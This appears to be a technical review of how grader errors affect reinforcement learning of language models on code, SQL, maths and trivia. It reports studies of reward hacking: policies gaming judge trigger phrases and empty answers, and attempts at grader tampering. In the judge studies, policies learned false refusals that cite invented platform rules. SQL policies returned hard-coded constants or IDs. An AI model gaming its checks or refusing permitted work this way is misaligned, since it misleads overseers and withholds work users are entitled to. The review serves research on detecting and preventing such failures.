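Some models improve at mathematics even when many rewards are wrong, so similar gains don't prove that the rewards were equally accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and to 75.9% with correct rewards.

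The size of the gain also depends on the starting score, and comparing five scorers on the same answers can't show whether the untrained model was tested fairly. A gain of 33 points means that Qwen started at 67% or below with 32 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an untrained model of similar size, scored 95.2% on mathematics with the strong judge. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower starting scores than the official ones. They list answer formats, sampling temperature and limits on answer length among the likely causes. If a length limit cut off many of the untrained model's answers, all five scorers would mark them wrong, and all five would show a gain that came partly from learning to write shorter answers.

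### Code scores near the ceiling

The code evaluation used 421 problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. Before training, both judges accepted at least one of the 32 answers for more than 95% of the problems. That left about 20 problems on which training could show improvement.

With 32 answers per problem, Pass@32 counts each problem as solved or unsolved, so every gain is a whole number of problems. Two models trained on the strong judge's rewards differed only in their random seed. Both gained 0.71 points (three problems) when the strong judge scored them, but 0.48 and 1.43 points (two and six problems) when the weak judge did. The smallest gain for any judge-trained model under either judge was 0.24 points, or one problem.

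These are also net figures, so a gain of three problems could mean three new successes, or thirteen new successes and ten new failures. Fetanat no longer had the original verdicts for each problem, so he couldn't calculate how much of the gain might be due to chance.

Single-attempt scores leave more room for improvement. The strong judge accepted 84.0% of the untrained model's answers and between 85.3% and 85.5% of those from the three judge-trained models. The weak judge accepted 81.4% before training and 82.2% to 82.5% after. Scores rose slightly under both judges, but neither judge's scores reliably showed which trained model was best. Under the strong judge, the model from the first seed scored higher than the model from the second at one attempt, lower at eight, and the same at 32.

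The disagreement is clearer for the model trained on execution tests. Under the strong judge, its Pass@32 was 95.72%, slightly below the untrained model's 95.96% and below the 96.67% of a model trained on that judge's verdicts. Under the weak judge, the test-trained model scored higher than the judge-trained one, at 96.2% against 96.0%. The gap between the two trained models is four problems out of 421 under the strong judge and about one under the weak judge.

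### Faults in the execution grader

An audit found four defects in Fetanat's execution grader that let wrong programs pass, so running the code did not reliably settle such a dispute. An early version, for example, could define the test function for a HumanEval problem without calling it, and then record a pass.

Fetanat withdrew the results for three code models that had been trained on rewards from the faulty grader, which left only judge-trained models in the code comparison. The test-trained model in the companion study is almost certainly one of the three, so even with perfect scoring, the two studies would be comparing models trained by a judge with a model trained on broken tests.

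The defects also spoiled a planned measure of reward hacking, which compared the score used as the reward with a more trusted score at the end of training. The difference was exactly zero for the three models trained on the faulty grader and for no other code model. Fetanat reads the zeros as a sign of the defect, although a zero would normally suggest that there was no reward hacking. A grader used for both training and evaluation can accept the same wrong program each time.

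Fetanat then built a stricter grader. It counts a pass only if the program sends an explicit success signal after the tests finish, so a program that quits early without an error fails. The grader accepted all 421 reference solutions and rejected every deliberately bad program that Fetanat tried, including some that forged the success signal.

The untrained model's Pass@128, its score with 128 attempts per problem, was 44.18% with this grader and 97.15% with the strong judge. Fetanat first took the 53-point gap as evidence that the judge was far too generous, but later withdrew that reading because most of the gap came from missing function names.

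MBPP's tests call a function by a particular name, but Fetanat's prompts for the MBPP problems didn't give that name. A model that solved the task under another name failed every test. About 94% of the untrained Qwen model's failed MBPP answers ended in an error because the expected name didn't exist. When Fetanat added the names to the prompts and generated new answers, Pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38% for Qwen and from 16.7% to 81.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

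Others had met the same problem. *MultiPL-E* (2022), which adapts MBPP to other programming languages, notes that the original prompts show the test assertions, which contain the function name. Its developers hid the assertions but added a function signature, since a model would otherwise make up a name. A model may still get a visible name wrong when it looks odd. *CRPE* (2025) reports that 30 of one model's 104 failures on MBPP were due to function names alone. In one, the model had changed `check_Consecutive` to the more conventional `check_consecutive`.

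With the new MBPP result and the old HumanEval result combined, the untrained model scores about 85% by execution, so the gap between this score and the judge's falls from 53 points to about 12. Renaming the functions in the original answers gives nearly the same gap, 11.9 points.

HumanEval prompts state the function's name, so its results give the cleanest estimate of the judge's leniency. On HumanEval, the judge scored the two untrained models 5 to 9 points higher than execution did. At 128 attempts, the 95% interval for Qwen's gap is 1.8 to 9.8 points. The judge does seem to credit the models with some problems they can't solve, but far fewer than the first comparison suggested.

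### A repeat run with invalid code

In the companion study, Fetanat generated 128 new answers per problem from the untrained model, the test-trained model and one judge-trained model. In the first run, Python's parser had accepted about 99.6% of the answers from each. In the second run it still accepted 99.6% of the untrained model's answers, but only 37.0% of the test-trained model's and 33.1% of the judge-trained model's.

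Nearly all the bad answers had the same fault, a closing bracket too many or of the wrong kind, as in this line:

```python
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

Python checks the syntax of a whole program before running any of it, so one such bracket keeps the program from running. The code around it usually looked plausible. Answers cut off at the length limit would have had an unclosed bracket instead, but Fetanat found only one of those among the judge-trained model's 36,051 invalid answers.

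Pass@32 as scored by the strong judge fell only slightly, from 96.67% to 93.95% for the judge-trained model and from 95.72% to 92.70% for the test-trained model. The 95% intervals for both changes only just exclude zero. Someone who saw only these scores could easily have missed that two thirds of the judge-trained model's programs would not start.

The judge approved 60.56% of that model's invalid answers and 83.35% of its valid ones. Invalid code made up 59% of the model's approved answers. The judge may have treated the extra bracket as a slip in an otherwise correct solution, as a human marking an exam might, but these approvals are still false accepts because the code has to run.

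The weak judge did better, approving 30.4% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers and 81.6% of the valid ones. Its Pass@32 for that model dropped from 96.0% to 80.0%. It is unclear why the smaller model was more sensitive. The comparison covers only two sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024, and both had to answer without reasoning. The current models in Farrag's experiment let through only about 1% of buggy programs, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how a judge from late 2026 would behave.

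### How Pass@k hides the damage

With k independent attempts at a problem, each with a probability p of acceptance, the Pass@k score for that problem is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If a model's acceptance rate p on a problem falls from 90% to 10%, its Pass@1 score falls by 80 points, but its Pass@32 score falls by about three, from nearly 100% to 97%.

In practice, researchers draw a larger number of answers, n, count how many the grader accepts, c, and work out the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimator:

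```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a grader accepts only 4 of 128 answers to a problem, Pass@32 for that problem is still 0.69.

More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and a judge accepts 5% of its wrong answers. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong answer is 81% with 32 attempts and over 99% with 128. Real errors tend to repeat on the same problem, so the chance grows more slowly, but the problem still counts as solved if the judge accepts a single wrong answer.

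The three graders' scores for the second run show the effect:

| Grader | Attempts | Untrained | Test-trained | Judge-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | 1 | 84.12% | 67.45% | 68.10% |
| Strong judge | 32 | 96.10% | 92.70% | 93.95% |
| Strong judge | 128 | 97.15% | 95.25% | 96.44% |
| Strong judge plus syntax check | 1 | 83.92% | 30.05% | 27.59% |
| Strong judge plus syntax check | 32 | 96.05% | 59.23% | 58.74% |
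| Strong judge plus syntax check | 128 | 97.15% | 66.27% | 66.51% |
| Execution | 1 | 33.74% | 12.39% | 11.42% |
| Execution | 32 | 42.88% | 26.32% | 24.73% |
| Execution | 128 | 44.18% | 30.17% | 28.27% |

With one attempt, the strong judge scores the judge-trained model 16 points below the untrained one. With 128 attempts, the difference is 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Measured by execution, the two models still differ by 16 points at 128 attempts.

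The judge scored the judge-trained model's answers at 96.44%, while execution scored the same answers at 28.27%. Missing function names lower the execution score by an unknown amount, since Fetanat supplied names only to untrained models. But the judge's score is certainly too high. For 105 of the 421 problems, all 128 of the judge-trained model's answers were invalid Python, so its true Pass@128 can't be above about 75%. The judge must have accepted invalid Python as correct for at least 90 problems.

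Fetanat also ran a controlled version of the experiment, adding one extra bracket to a chosen share of the untrained model's 32 answers to each problem. When about 60% of the answers had the extra bracket, the strong judge's Pass@32 fell from 96.20% to 95.96%, a loss of one problem. When practically all of them had it, Pass@32 was still 91.92%, although none of the programs could run. This is the firmest evidence in either study because it doesn't depend on what went wrong with the trained models.

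Pass@32 measured by execution also changed little under the 60% damage, falling from 42.8% to 41.1%. A model that often solves a problem will usually still have an intact solution among 32 attempts, so Pass@32 is insensitive to this damage even with a sound grader. The judge's Pass@1, by contrast, dropped from 84.0% to 69.2%.

Pass@k is still useful for measuring what a model can reach in several tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses it that way, and uses Pass@1 to measure reliability because a user normally sees one answer. It warns against switching between the two without saying so. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k from 2 to 32, because larger values make flawed reasoning too likely to produce a correct answer by chance. Even 32 is too high with a judge as lenient as Fetanat's.

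### Adding a syntax check

Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that pass Python's syntax check alongside every judge score. The check needs no tests and doesn't run the code. The `ast.parse` function in Python's standard library parses the program and reports an error if the syntax is invalid. In the second run, the share was 33.1% instead of 99.6%, which would have revealed the problem at once.

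The check can also work as a gate, counting an answer only if the judge approves it and the parser accepts it. The gate hardly changed the untrained model's scores, but it cut the judge-trained model's Pass@1 from 68.10% to 27.59% and its Pass@128 from 96.44% to 66.51%. The gate can't reject a program that would have run, as long as the software extracts the right part of the response and uses the right version of Python.

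A gated Pass@k can still hide damage. In the experiment with added brackets, when 60% of the answers were broken, the gated Pass@32 fell only from 96.0% to 94.8%, while the gated Pass@1 fell from 83.7% to 33.6%. It's therefore better to report the share of valid answers separately than to rely on the gate alone.

Valid syntax also proves very little about a program. A function that returns the wrong number parses as well as one that returns the right number. The shop's query for 'cancelled' orders also passes a SQL parser. The check is still useful because it takes almost no compute and code that fails it is definitely invalid.

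Finding subtler changes in a judge's behavior requires comparing its verdicts with human ones. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports such an audit for a judge of code repairs, using 100 answers from each of four trained models. Agreement was between 89% and 91% for all four, and the judge's mild tendency to accept too much was similar across them. This is good evidence that its scores could rank the models fairly, even if all the scores were a little high. A similar audit of Fetanat's strong judge would have uncovered the invalid programs after a handful of answers.

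### Where the extra brackets came from

The evidence suggests that the judge's rewards did not teach the model to write broken code. The test-trained model had the same fault at nearly the same rate. A faulty test grader can't explain this, because code with a syntax error fails any test that has to load it. Both models had also written valid code in the first run, after training.

Training on the judge's verdicts should also have made extra brackets rarer, though more slowly than training on an execution reward. In the controlled experiment, the strong judge accepted 84.1% of the answers before Fetanat added a bracket and 60.2% of the same answers afterward. In a GRPO group with both kinds of answer, the valid ones would therefore earn more on average.

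The judge-trained model's answers seem to have been ordinary apart from bracket errors. If its ability to solve the problems was unchanged, its valid answers should have passed the tests about as often as the untrained model's, and they did. It passed on 11.42% of its attempts, and 33.10% of its attempts were valid Python, so about 34.5% of the valid ones passed, compared with 33.9% for the untrained model. This comparison is rough because valid answers were more common on some problems than on others and tended to be shorter.

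Fetanat lists possible causes, including corrupted model files, a changed chat template (the format that wraps a prompt before the model receives it) and differences in how the software split text into tokens or generated it. The untrained model went through the same script without trouble, which suggests the problem was specific to the trained models' files. The script loads each model's tokenizer, which converts between text and tokens, from that model's own directory, so a fault in those files could have affected only the trained models.

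The surviving records can't settle the matter. Fetanat found no record of the tokenizer or chat template used in the first run, and no checksums (short codes that show whether a file has changed) for the trained models. The saved answers from that run still exist, but without checksums nobody can show that the same weights produced both sets of answers.

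## What a model learns from the judge that rewards it

The extra brackets in Fetanat's models probably came from faulty files, so they are little evidence of what a model learns from a judge's verdicts. Other researchers have studied this more directly, by adding known errors to a reward or by training one model on another's scores. Some of their experiments use Python problems, but many use arithmetic, trivia or general writing. Reward errors probably affect training on those tasks and on code in similar ways, though the size of the effect may differ.

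### Random errors in rewards for code

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three tests. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. To corrupt the reward, with probability p they inverted every test result for a group of rollouts, choosing at random again each time training returned to a problem. They then evaluated the models on 90 other problems with uninverted test results.

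Qwen3-8B scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training on correct rewards, where 1 means that every program passed every test. Inverting the rewards in up to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than 0.01, inverting 30% lowered it by 0.02, and inverting 40% lowered it substantially. The 95% interval for the 20% setting runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one.

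The arithmetic explains this tolerance. Inverting a group changes each reward r to 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage A. The expected advantage is therefore

```
(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A
```

At p = 0.2, the update keeps 60% of its average strength and still points the right way. At p = 0.5, nothing is left. (This ignores clipping, GRPO's limit on each update.)

Inverting the rewards of individual rollouts did more damage than inverting those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.864 with individual inversions, 0.891 with whole-group inversions and 0.900 with correct rewards. Plesner and colleagues had only two runs for the 0.864 figure, but GLM4-9B showed a similar drop. One reason may be the effect on groups in which all eight programs are wrong. Inverting the whole group turns eight zeros into eight ones, so all the advantages stay at zero.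 Inverting a single reward gives that wrong program an advantage of +2.65. At 10% per rollout, at least one of the eight rewards flips in 57% of groups.

False accepts also seem to harm training more than false rejects do. Gupta and Joshi compare two of the runs in which Rad and colleagues corrupted test results for Python code, both with a gap t − f of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, against 20.8 with correct rewards. The difference may arise because dividing by the group's spread weakens the update when a grader accepts many wrong programs.

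Tolerance for wrong rewards also varies between models. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-7B coped with reversed rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, but Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% in the same study. At 30%, t − f is still 0.4, so the simple theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Part of that loss may come from their training setup, which left out clipping. Restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

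### Errors that repeat

A real grader usually makes the same mistake each time it grades the same output. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to simulating grader errors with random flips for this reason. Its mathematics experiments replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score across five benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The paper attributes one earlier finding of robustness to noise mainly to correct answers in a set that was supposed to contain only wrong ones.

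Repeated errors can also be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied MBPP's original tests, which pass certain wrong programs every time. These false accepts inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat, so the policy was not learning to produce more of them.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test results with a model's predictions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to replacing execution with a judge. The judge read each program and its three tests and predicted which tests would pass, without running anything. Qwen3-8B started at 0.487, and its best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter judge. Those gains were 93% and 53% of the gain from execution.

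These results favor large judges, but each comes from a single run, and the judge had the expected outputs from the tests, which a judge with only a question and a schema doesn't have. Gupta and Joshi describe another comparison, in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, while those at 92% or more improved it. They warn that a judge's accuracy only roughly predicts whether training will improve the policy or make it worse.

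### Errors that a policy learns to trigger

In one arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the policy could trigger false accepts itself, because the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The policy began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, presented as the program's output, rather than simply adding the word to its usual answers. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

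When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly. Accuracy stalled at 64.3%, because every answer already earned full reward and getting more of them right could not raise it. The policy did not exploit a keyword that worked only half the time.

Real judges can have triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In a mathematics experiment with another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The policy converged on these within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge on the triggers already found prevented such collapses, but a new search found other triggers that the fine-tuned judge still accepted 9 to 31% of the time. An empty answer would fail any test that calls a function, so an execution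 reward would have stopped this exploit.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge is harder to game when it writes out its reasoning. The tasks were general instructions, such as requests for essays, rather than code with tests. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b served as the reference judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scored examples.

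The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. GRPO then rewarded them more the closer their scores came to gpt-oss-120b's, which mainly taught them to stop producing malformed output. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies of four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 new instructions.

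Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up gaming it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with gpt-oss-120b as well. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to refuse. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected used this strategy. gpt-oss-120b still gave such outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote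 its prompt to guard against them.

The trick also worked on an unrelated judge, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers in the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The Llama policy beat the baseline model there about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The other two policies did not do as well.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement.

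| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High, through false refusals |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High, through false refusals |

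The third and fourth judges agreed with the standard almost equally well but had opposite effects. A plausible reason is that the small judges picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so outputs that fooled them also fooled it. If so, reward hacking continued under the reasoning judges in a form the standard couldn't detect. Checking one judge with a stronger one is therefore not enough. Code is easier to check because a refusal contains no program and fails every test.

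### Which errors spread to new questions

A wrong verdict does limited harm if the policy repeats the mistake only on the question where it earned the reward. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used 814 training runs on trivia questions to examine which errors spread to other questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned to either answer or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

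A grader's errors on individual answers mostly affected the policy only on the questions where they occurred. One artificial grader accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule that picked out 35% of all question-and-answer pairs. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorized the ones it rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36%, no more than chance. Training with graders that had the right answers also helped little on new questions, correcting only about one extra answer per hundred.

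Errors about a category did spread. The judges, which had no reference answers, gave lower scores to capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, than to those of present-day ones. One judge gave Rome a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected the answer because Yue and Vance had raised its threshold to about 0.98. They had raised it because a policy trained with a lenient judge never learns to withhold an answer.

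Llama's 750 training questions included 12 about former states that it answered correctly, but this judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer for 98% of the 187 former states whose capitals it had previously named correctly, none of which were in the training questions. With the words "I don't know" blocked, it gave the right capital for 94% of the states it had refused to answer about, so training had not erased most of those answers.

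To check the cause, they built a grader that let them set the verdicts on the 12 answers by hand while keeping everything else the same. When the grader was about as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals if it accepted all 12 answers and 90% if it rejected them all. With a stricter grader, Llama refused 31% if none of the 12 were rejected, 85% if four were and 97% if all were. Strictness alone therefore increased refusals, but rejecting a handful of answers in one category increased them much more.

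Combining judges didn't help, because they had the same bias. A majority vote of five still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two policies lost 85% and 95% of the category. The bias wasn't visible in the overall refusal rate either. Policies trained by the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by category before training and the policy's refusals by category afterward.

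They also tried a grader with no outside knowledge, which rewarded the answer that most of the untrained policy's samples gave. Its average score was 0.2 points out of 100 lower than the answer key's, and the policy lost only 9 to 11% of the former-state capitals.

A similar bias could affect SQL training. A judge that rejects the shop's correct query because the code 'X' looks unexplained may reject correct queries on other tables for the same reason. The policy might then learn to avoid coded values even in databases it has never seen. This is a guess, because the experiment covered only short factual answers and let its policies collect half the reward by not answering, which text-to-SQL training rarely allows.

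### When every rollout gets the same score

A judge can make no harmful errors and still be useless if it lacks within-group resolution, the ability to distinguish between the rollouts in a group. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove what happens when the score from a judge with no within-group resolution is combined with execution.

In their system, the policy writes only the reasoning for a programming problem. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, turns the reasoning into a program, and tests check the program. The reward for a rollout is

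```
reward = 0.5·V + 0.5·s·u
```

V is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, and s is the judge's score for the reasoning, from 0 to 1. The uplift u is the second model's success rate with this reasoning minus its success rate without any.

Let q_i be the probability of passing with reasoning i, and q_0 the probability without reasoning. If the judge gives every rollout in the group the same score c, the expected reward of rollout i is

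```
0.5·q_i + 0.5·c·(q_i − q_0) = 0.5·(1 + c)·q_i − 0.5·c·q_0
```

The last term is the same for every rollout, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. The factor 0.5·(1 + c) is positive and multiplies both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels in the division. The result is (q_i − mean(q)) / std(q), the same advantage execution alone would give. The constant score therefore adds no ranking information. If it were the only reward, every advantage would be zero.

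Han and colleagues came close to this case in practice when they prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to grade reasoning on a detailed scale. Of the 600 scores they logged, 573 were a perfect 1.0. The policy trained with this judge averaged 51.5% on four code benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for one trained on execution alone. The judge produced no measurable improvement, as the lemma predicts.

Most judges fall between constant scores and perfect separation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured ties during training on medical and scientific questions, not code. The judge marked each answer true or false on a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They counted the pairs of answers with equal rewards and the groups in which all eight answers tied. If six answers in a group receive a reward of 0.8, one receives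 0.6 and one receives 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but the policy can still learn from the group because some rewards differ.

Between 26% and 69% of pairs were tied, depending on the policy, the judge and its prompt, and 3% to 39% of groups were uniform. In one setting, asking the judge to check all the criteria in one call raised the share of uniform groups from 3% to 34%. A judge that only marks a whole program right or wrong can give just two rewards, so it should produce even more ties than one that checks a list of criteria.

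Having the judge rate answers from 0 to 10 instead of true or false reduced ties in all eight comparisons. The resulting policies scored higher in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of eight with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. Measured against three larger models, however, that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, so finer scores can help training even when they are somewhat less accurate. Ties don't always do harm, though. The setting with the most ties produced medical scores of 0.262 and 0.323, while a version of the same prompt with half as many ties produced 0.261 and 0.321.

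### What "unstable" means

diicell's one-word description of judge-only training, "unstable", could refer to several of these outcomes. Researchers use the word and its relatives for quite different things:

| Study | Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 4B judge | Python | Plateau: the true score stopped well below the level reached with execution |
| Egashira and colleagues | Arithmetic | Delay, plateau or collapse, depending on the planted error |
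| Liu and colleagues, non-reasoning judges | General instructions | Reward kept rising while quality fell |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning judges | General instructions | Reward and the standard's scores both rose while answers became false refusals |
| Yue and Vance | Trivia | Some runs collapsed into "I don't know" and others with the same settings did not |

The last row shows how results differed between seeds. Four of six Qwen runs on one dataset collapsed in this way even though the reward came from an answer key, because strict text matching against the key rejected 37 to 39% of correct answers. A single run would have shown only success or only total failure.

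Zhang and colleagues apply "stability" to the judge rather than to training, measuring how often its verdicts agree when it judges the same item five times. A judge can be perfectly stable by this measure and always wrong. True oscillation during training is rarer in this literature. The nearest case is what Gupta and Joshi call a rebound, in which a policy tries to tamper with its grader, fails, goes back to solving the task legitimately, and later succeeds at tampering.

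A model's score can fall during training even when no judge is involved. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on test results with no added errors, its score peaked at 0.658 early in training and ended at 0.505. Showing that a judge caused unstable training therefore requires a matching run with execution rewards.

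## When the database approves a wrong query

An execution reward for SQL compares the results of a generated query and a reference query on one database. A wrong query earns full reward whenever it happens to return the same result as the reference query. The reference query also counts as correct even if the person who wrote it made a mistake.

### Ten customers and ten orders

Rai and colleagues give an example of a lucky match, a wrong query that returns the right result by chance. The question was how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, but their model counted distinct orders. In the database that the model could query, every buyer had placed exactly one order, so both counts were 10 and the wrong query received full reward. On a changed copy of the database, where two customers had placed five orders between them, the reference query returned 12 and the model's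 query returned 15.

A wrong query is more likely to return the right result by luck when the answer depends on few rows. The researchers generated retail databases of different sizes and wrote buggy versions of the reference queries, with errors such as ignoring refunds or counting a customer once per order. With 50 customers, 29.2% of the buggy queries returned the right result. That share fell to 0.8% with 500 customers and 0.24% with 5,000. A large database helps less when a question is about one city in one year, because the answer may still depend on only a dozen rows.

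The way results are compared can also let wrong queries pass. *DualSQL* notes that BIRD and Spider compare results as sets, which discards duplicate rows and row order. If the right answer lists Ann and Ben once each, a query that returns Ann three times and Ben once still matches. The same comparison rejects a correct query that returns its columns in a different order. *DualSQL* replaces it with a comparison that keeps duplicates, tries different column orders, and checks row order only if the reference query sorts the rows.

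### Running the query on hidden copies

Rai and colleagues run each final query on the original database and on two or three changed copies that the policy never sees. They call these copies counterfactual databases. The reference query also runs on every copy, so the expected answer changes with the data. The rewards are

```
C_k    = 1 if the query matches the reference on database k, otherwise 0

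single = C_0
strict = C_0 × C_1 × … × C_K
mean   = C_0 × (C_1 + … + C_K) / K
```

where database 0 is the original and K is the number of copies. A query that matches on the original and on one of two copies gets 1 from the single-database reward, 0 from the strict reward and 0.5 from the mean reward.

Each copy has one kind of change to the rows that the question concerns. Some changes, such as adding new customers, alter the right answer. Others keep the right answer the same but add rows that expose a particular bug. For example, a second order for an existing customer exposes a query that counts orders instead of customers, and splitting a payment into two instalments exposes a join that counts the same sale twice. In the shop example, deleting order 3 made the correct query and the 'cancelled' query both return 3. If a new customer were then added whose only order has the code X, the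 correct query would still return 3, but the 'cancelled' query would return 4.

Before training, the researchers tested the rewards on 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 buggy ones and 2,839 deliberate hacks. Of the hacks, 1,302 returned the right answer as a constant, 1,302 returned no rows, and 235 picked out rows by ID numbers that a policy could have looked up in the original database.

| Databases and comparison | Buggy queries with full reward | Hacks with full reward | Correct queries rejected |
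|---|---|---|---|
| Original only, duplicates ignored | 37.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Original only, duplicates counted | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Original and hidden copies, duplicates counted | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0% |

The 54.1% consists of all the constants and hard-coded IDs, so these tricks always worked on one database. With the copies, all the constants failed, and only 54 queries with hard-coded IDs passed, on copies that had kept the same IDs.

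The copies were less effective against honest bugs. The share of buggy queries that earned full reward fell by 43%, short of the researchers' goal of halving it. Most of the remaining bugs could be exposed only by rows that the randomly chosen copies did not contain. Choosing the copies with knowledge of the bugs cut the share to 1.5%, but a developer seldom knows in advance which mistakes a policy will make. Copies from a second generator, written without reference to the bug categories, did about as well as the random ones, letting 17.2% of buggy queries and 2.3% of hacks earn full reward.

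A single database with 150 customers, as many as the original and two copies combined, caught more bugs, letting 7.8% through. But it gave full reward to every constant and every hard-coded ID, because a policy can look up answers in a large database as easily as in a small one. The two methods address different problems, so a developer could train on a large database and keep a changed copy hidden. The copies took about a millisecond of computing time per rollout.

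### A stricter reward but no better model

In the training comparison mentioned earlier, Rai and colleagues used the mean reward as the multi-database reward and used the same three random seeds for it and the single-database reward. A test answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference on five databases. The starting model, which had already learned from scripted examples, scored 9.4% on the retail questions.

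| Seed | Single-database reward | Mean reward | Difference | Difference on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 | +1.6 |

With each seed taken as one observation, the 95% intervals for the average differences are −13.7 to +7.3 points for the retail questions and −3.2 to +6.4 points for Spider. Both intervals include zero, so the experiment can't show which reward trains the better model.

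The main reason is probably that the two rewards rarely disagreed. The policy matched the reference on the original database in 84 to 88% of its training rollouts, and only 5 to 8% of those matches were lucky. The rewards therefore differed on about 5 to 7% of rollouts, and many of these differences had no effect on training. If all six rollouts in a group count orders instead of customers, the single-database reward gives each of them 1 and the mean reward gives each the same lower score, so the advantages are zero under both rewards. In one run of 240 groups, the mean reward produced unequal scores in 28 groups, and the single-database reward would have done so in 26.

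So few groups contributed to the updates that chance may have mattered more than the choice of reward. In addition, 214 of the 331 test questions required the policy to deal with superseded records, such as a customer's former tier, and no training question did.

The researchers also trained on 36 hard prompts, chosen so that 89% of the starting model's matches were lucky. Lucky matches rose from 58.8% of rollouts early in training to 72.9% at the end under the single-database reward, but stayed at about 53% under the strict reward. This suggests that training with a single database can teach a policy to write lucky queries when it rarely finds correct ones.

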